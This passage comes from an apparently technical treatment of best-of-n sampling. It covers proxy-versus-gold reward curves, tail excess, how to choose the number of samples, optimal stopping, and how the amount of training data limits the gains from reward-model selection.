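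The proxy curve didn't match the normal model exactly either. The model predicts a nearly straight line in d, but the measured curve was slightly concave, bending at low KL and then growing roughly linearly. A straight line fitted it badly, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it. A long lower tail of bad answers would produce such a bend, but the bend gives no information about β, because the gold curve depends only on the order of the proxy scores.

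In a repeat of the experiment, a larger language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The calibration curve must therefore have turned at about the same quantile for both models. It isn't clear whether that would hold for models that differ more.

The quadratic form must fail at large enough n. It implies that the loss grows without limit, whereas A_n approaches the value of Q at the very top of the scores, which is finite whenever true reward has a lower limit. The formula is best treated as a good description of the measured range.

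Aouad and colleagues revisited the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain at any n. This peak gain grew roughly as √(ln M), with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well.

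They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model with normal gold rewards. The gain can't exceed σ_V √(2 min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))), where KL is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. In this model, the gain eventually stops growing with n because the training comparisons contain too little information, so limited training data can produce a plateau even without exponential error tails.

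### Results on real candidate pools

With correctness as the gold reward, Gui and colleagues summarised the top of each calibration curve by its *tail excess*, the average true reward of the candidates in a top share of the scores, such as the top 1%, minus the average over all candidates. A negative value means that the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than a random pick, so selection will do harm once n is large enough for most winners to come from that group.

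In one study, the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level word problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. With the question, none of the eight curves had a statistically clear fall up to n = 256. Without it, only the curve for Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 did, peaking at n = 4 and then falling 6 percentage points by n = 256, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8 points.

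Two further tests on the same answers were meant to find the cause. One replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, and the other paired each answer with a question from a different problem.

| What Tulu-3 8B received | Pairs ranked correctly | Top-1% excess (points) | Best n | Fall by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, not clear |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
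| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, not clear |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, not clear |

The fall disappears when a placeholder replaces the question, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. The answer-only format also put the answer where the user's message normally goes, and that unfamiliar layout may have distorted the reward model's scores. An analyst who measures a fall should check the input format before attributing the fall to the reward model.

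In this case, the correlation is still positive at 58% accuracy, so the normal model predicts a gain at every n, but the answers with the top 1% of scores were already bad. Low accuracy alone wasn't enough to cause this, because the same reward model ranked 57% of pairs correctly on GSM8K without the question, and its curve there had no clear fall.

The other study used the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks mentioned earlier, with only 32 answers per prompt. The excess of the top four answers was negative in six combinations, all of them in MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

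| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Top-four excess (points) | Best n | Fall by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The last four reward models ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not. Their scores correlated negatively with correctness, and the normal model forecasts a loss from n = 2 onwards, so measuring the correlation on MBPP+ would have been enough to warn of the loss. Only the first two had a positive correlation but did poorly at the top of their score range, and only Eurus-7B's curve had a statistically clear rise and fall. This is weak evidence that reward models have failures that the correlation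 doesn't reveal at n up to 32. It doesn't conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, who tested much larger n and much smaller proxies.

The errors depended on the language model as well as the reward model. For Eurus-7B, the top-four excess was +13 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −13 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five, the excess also changed sign between language models. Incorrect programs that got high scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more often free of syntax errors, and more often accompanied by an explanation outside the code. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only associations and did not test whether the features caused the high scores.

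### What each kind of mismatch means

Applying the estimator with the gold reward as the selector helps show whether the proxy is to blame for a shortfall from the forecast. If true reward is normally distributed, this curve follows σ_V m_n. If it levels off early, the pool has too few excellent answers, and no reward model could have reached the forecast. The gain from the proxy divided by the gain from the gold reward should equal ρ at every n.

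| Measured curve | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the forecast by the same factor at every n | Wrong value of ρσ_V, often from pooling prompts | Slope within each prompt |
| Falls from n = 2 onwards | Negative correlation | Pairwise accuracy below 50% |
| Fits at small n, then levels off | Exponential error tail, a ceiling on true reward, or too little training data | Gold selector's curve, then the log plot of errors |
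| Peaks, then drops towards the starting average | Heavy-tailed error, or error that depends on true reward | Errors of good and bad answers separately |
| Rises, then drops below the starting average | Error that depends on true reward | Spread of scores at each level of gold reward |
| Rises, falls and rises again | A cluster of large errors, or a mixture of prompts | The highest-scoring answers, and each type of prompt |
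| Rises faster than the forecast at large n | Heavy tails in both rewards, or error widest among good answers | Gold selector's curve |

Some causes of a mismatch produce the same curve. A constant-factor mismatch can come from a wrong ρ or a wrong σ_V. Only their product enters the forecast, so separating them requires the gold selector's curve. Heavy-tailed error and dependent error are harder to tell apart because both can bend Q in the same way and bring true reward back to its starting average. Normal error does this when its spread is widest for average answers. If the measured curve stays above its starting point, the analyst has to compare the scores of good and bad answers directly.

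At small n, even very different causes are hard to separate, as in the earlier example of normal and Laplace error. The ratio of the gains at two values of n is a better test than either gain alone, but it requires a pool large enough to estimate the gain reliably at the larger n.

A fault that the gold measure shares with the proxy doesn't appear in the curve. Detecting one requires judging the winners at the largest n by other means, such as having people compare them blind with random candidates.

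## Choosing how many samples to draw

Each extra answer costs as much to write as the last one but adds less true reward, so at some n the next answer isn't worth its cost. When the normal model holds, this n follows from the forecast. The true gain is ρσ_V m_n, and m_n grows at nearly the same rate as √(2 ln n), whose slope is 1/(n√(2 ln n)). One more answer therefore adds about

ρσ_V/(n√(2 ln n))

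to true reward. If c is the cost of one answer in units of true reward, the best n solves

n√(2 ln n) = ρσ_V/c

The approximation is 12% too high at n = 4, almost exact at n = 8, and 5% to 8% too low from n = 16 to n = 1,000. For very small n, differences between tabulated values of m_n are better.

### A worked example

The hardest input to set is c, because it needs an exchange rate between quality and money. With σ_V = 10 marks and ρ = 0.6 again, ρσ_V is 6 marks. If writing and scoring one answer costs a tenth of a cent, and the user would pay 2 cents for one extra mark, then c is 0.05 marks and n√(2 ln n) has to equal 6/0.05 = 120. Trial and error gives n = 44, and the exact values of m_n give 47.

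| n | True gain (marks) | Cost of extra answers (marks) | Net gain (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.54 | 0.35 | 8.19 |
| 24 | 11.69 | 1.15 | 10.54 |
| 47 | 13.35 | 2.30 | 11.05 |
| 94 | 14.91 | 4.65 | 10.26 |
| 200 | 16.48 | 9.95 | 6.53 |

Halving n from its best value lowers the net gain by 5%, and doubling it lowers the net gain by 7%. A rough estimate of ρσ_V is therefore good enough for choosing n, although it may be too rough for forecasting the gain.

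The compute total should include scoring, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends. This matters most for selection methods that compare every answer with every other one, because the number of comparisons grows as n². If each comparison took a tenth as much compute as generating an answer, the best n in the example would fall from 47 to 19.

Prompts also differ in how much their answers vary, so the best n differs between them. Li and colleagues propose forecasting each prompt's top score from a small pilot sample, then giving more of a fixed number of samples to the prompts where the forecast rises fastest. The stopping rule in *BEACON* (2025) similarly draws more samples when the scores are more spread out. Both methods use only the proxy, which can send samples to the wrong prompts. Suppose the score is true reward plus noise, with σ_V = 1 and a noise standard deviation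 of 0.5 on prompt A, and σ_V = 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 2 on prompt B. The scores vary 1.8 times as much on B, but an extra answer adds 7.4 times as much true reward on A.

### Stopping when a good answer appears

A program that writes answers one at a time can stop as soon as it has a good one. It should stop at the first answer whose value exceeds a threshold τ, chosen so that a new answer's average excess over τ (counting zero when it falls short) equals the cost of drawing it. The economist Martin Weitzman solved the general version of this problem in 1978.

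Best-of-n should use the calibrated score, which is the average true reward of candidates with a given proxy score. In the worked example, the calibrated score has a standard deviation of 6 marks, and the threshold τ is 2.01 standard deviations, or 12.0 marks, above the mean. With this threshold, the program writes 45 answers on average and gains 14.3 marks, while a fixed n would need about 70 answers for the same gain. The program's net gain is 12.09 marks, compared with 11.05 for the best fixed n.

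Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, adapted the rule to the realistic case where the distribution of scores is unknown in advance. Their program estimates the upper tail from the answers so far and stops when the best score exceeds a cautious estimate of the threshold. They tested four language models and two reward models on 200 prompts. For most quality targets, the program matched the quality of fixed best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer answers, which is about what the normal model predicts.

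The experiment used the reward model's own scores to measure quality, so it doesn't show whether true reward held up. Stopping early also means that the answers can't all be generated in parallel, so someone who needs a reply within seconds may prefer to generate 70 answers at once rather than 45 in sequence.

### More samples or a better scorer

With ρ = 0.6, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a true gain of 1.50σ_V. A reward model with ρ = 0.7 reaches the same gain with about 40 answers.

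| ρ | Answers needed to match 100 answers at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 460 |
| 0.6 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 13 |

Raising the correlation between proxy and true reward from 0.6 to 0.7 corresponds to raising pairwise accuracy from 70.5% to 74.7%. The better reward model needs 7 answers to match the expected true reward that the weaker one gets from 10, and about 220 to match what it gets from 1,000, so the saving is larger at larger n. A developer also pays for a better reward model once, but for extra samples on every prompt.

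Scoring each answer several times and averaging the results also raises ρ. If the errors are independent, averaging k scores divides the error variance by k. At ρ = 0.6 the error variance is 1.78σ_V², so two scorings raise ρ to 0.73 and four raise it to 0.83. Suppose scoring an answer once takes as much compute as writing it, and there is enough compute for 200 of these operations in total. Writing 100 answers and scoring each once gives a gain of 1.50σ_V. Writing 40 and scoring each four times gives 1.80σ_V, which is the best split. With 2,000 operations, the best split is about 250 answers with seven scorings each.

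*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) measured this trade-off by having a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solve competition mathematics problems and a reward model judge the solutions after writing out its reasoning. The best numbers of solutions and verifications both grew as power laws of the budget, with the number of solutions growing faster. The normal model predicts the same pattern.

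However, the calculation is too optimistic for most scorers. An ordinary reward model returns the same score every time, so scoring an answer again adds nothing. Scores from a language model that judges by sampling do vary, but averaging them removes only the random part of the error, not any consistent bias, such as favouring long answers.

### How training data limits the gain

More training comparisons are the usual route to a better reward model. Aouad and colleagues worked out how far they can raise the gain. Their law, which has the same form as the upper limit given earlier, is that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

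√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used in training and K is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to produce. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1 when n is large.

In the simplified model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ_V. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The selector sees M pairwise comparisons made before the prompt arrives, then picks a suitable response. Two separate arguments give upper bounds on its gain.

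The first uses only the KL budget. A choice made without looking at rewards has an average reward of μ, and the average of e^(t(reward − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ_V²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can change when the distribution moves by K nats. Applied here, it gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ_V²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ_V, which gives the tightest limit, yields a gain of at most σ_V √(2K).

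The second argument uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so choosing one that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the selector can't do better than the best of them. The Jensen's inequality argument that bounded m_n by √(2 ln n) then bounds the gain by σ_V √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where the added 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average response.

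Both limits apply, so only the smaller one matters. If 2pM is 100, the data limit is 3.04σ_V. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 3.72σ_V, which is about as small a gain as ten times as many samples would give.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM), so in best-of-n, n should grow in proportion to M. But the performance they prove a selector can achieve is lower. That guarantee comes from comparing every pair within a set of √(2M) responses, so it stops rising once n reaches a size proportional to √M. The theory therefore supports increasing n by a factor of 3 to 10 for ten times as much data. It doesn't give a starting value for n, because nobody knows p for a real reward model.

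They warn that a larger K risks overoptimisation, but that can't happen in the simplified model. Its ideal proxy is each response's average gold reward given the comparisons, so a larger K can waste samples but can't lower gold reward. Where measured gold reward curves fall, the cause must be that trained reward models differ from that ideal.

### The experiment behind the law

In the experiment described earlier, Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model for each of 1,000 training prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest gold gain each reached at any n.

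Each fit had the form a + b·f(M), with a and b free, and used ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. In the runs with noisy labels, 33.6% of the labels in the largest dataset differed from the exact labels. The table gives R² for four choices of f.

| Proxy size | Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
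| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it gives much weaker evidence for choosing between √(ln M) and ln M. For the smallest proxy the two fit equally well, and with noisy labels ln M fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(ln M) fits better by a statistically significant margin, with R² of 0.989 and 0.972. The two functions are hard to distinguish because, between M = 600 and M = 300,000, a rescaled ln M never differs from √(ln M) by more than about 2% of the total rise.

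The design limits the evidence about n in two ways. Each prompt always had 300 comparisons, so M grew only by adding prompts, from two prompts at 600 comparisons to all 1,000 at 300,000. The gains may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so the advice on how n should grow comes from the theory.

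The law held even though the gold rewards within a prompt were skewed, not normal. It also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a method that reweights every response by its score.

### When the assumptions are in doubt

An analyst who doubts the normal model can choose n from a measured calibration curve instead. Gui and colleagues recommend stopping at the first n whose estimated marginal gain is zero or negative. This finds the best n when the curve has a single peak, because drawing more samples after that point can't help.

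The rule also works when each sample carries a penalty c. For a single-peaked curve, the marginal gain shrinks at every step while it is positive, so the analyst can stop when it drops to c or below. In the pool of five marked answers, the marginal gains were +5, +2.5, −0.5 and −2 marks, so the best choice without a penalty is n = 3. With a penalty of 3 marks per answer, it would be n = 2.

Noise makes the rule harder to apply near a shallow peak. Gui and colleagues estimated the best n for the reward model Tulu-3 8B on competition mathematics from the exact curve and from smoothed versions of it. When the model was given both question and answer, the exact curve peaked at 68, while the smoothed ones peaked between 6 and 45. When it was given only the answer, which caused a real fall in true reward, every estimate was 3 or 4.

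A calibration curve with several turns can have a second, higher peak that the rule would miss. It is safer to compute the whole curve up to the pool size, take its highest point, and check any later peak on new prompts.

The pool size is also a hard limit on n, because a true-reward curve that is still rising at the largest n tested can fall beyond it. Li and colleagues' tail forecast doesn't remove this limit, because it extrapolates the proxy score, not the true reward. Using n = 1,000 therefore requires a pool of more than 1,000 candidates per prompt, and preferably several thousand.

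An analyst who knows only the correlation can use the worst-case bound given earlier to choose the n with the largest guaranteed gain. This gives n = 8 at ρ = 0.9 and n = 3 at ρ = 0.6, where the guaranteed gain is only 0.28σ_V. Both choices are very cautious.

### Capping n with held-out data

Noise exaggerates the peak of a measured curve, so Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half before choosing caps. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task described earlier, they did the following:

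1. On one half, they computed the tail excess of the four highest-scoring answers.
2. If it was negative, they chose the n with the most correct answers on that half, from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32. Otherwise they kept n = 32.
3. They measured the effect of that choice on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Over all 65 combinations, the caps raised correctness by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using n = 32, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.68. In the six code-generation combinations with a negative tail excess, the gain was 9.24 points, with an interval from 5.19 to 13.83. Those six gains alone account for the 0.85-point average over all 65 combinations, so the caps had almost no effect on average in the other 59.

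In four of the six cases, the best n on the full data was 1, so the cap there means not using the reward model at all. The gains for Eurus-7B (5.9 points) and Skywork-Llama-8B (3.9 points) are more informative because a little selection helped these models and more selection hurt. Only the Eurus-7B gain remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

*Soft best-of-n* is an alternative to a cap. It draws all n candidates and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A single setting controls how strongly it favours them. On the same data, with the setting chosen on half of the prompts, it gained 0.68 points overall and 9.16 points in the six bad combinations. The difference from the caps is within sampling error, and a cap needs far fewer candidates.

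Khalaf and colleagues found a larger benefit from soft selection when they reversed the proxy among its top scorers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. Their tuning method, like the caps, needs a one-time set of gold rewards, which they suggest getting from a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model.

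If drawing many samples is practical but the scorer is weak, changing the selection rule may be better than lowering n. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), best-of-n on problems from the AIME mathematics competition soon stopped improving as n grew, and eventually got worse. Rules that combined the scores with how often the candidates agreed on an answer kept improving from n = 2 to n = 128, and stayed 2.2% to 5.6% ahead of a simple majority vote.
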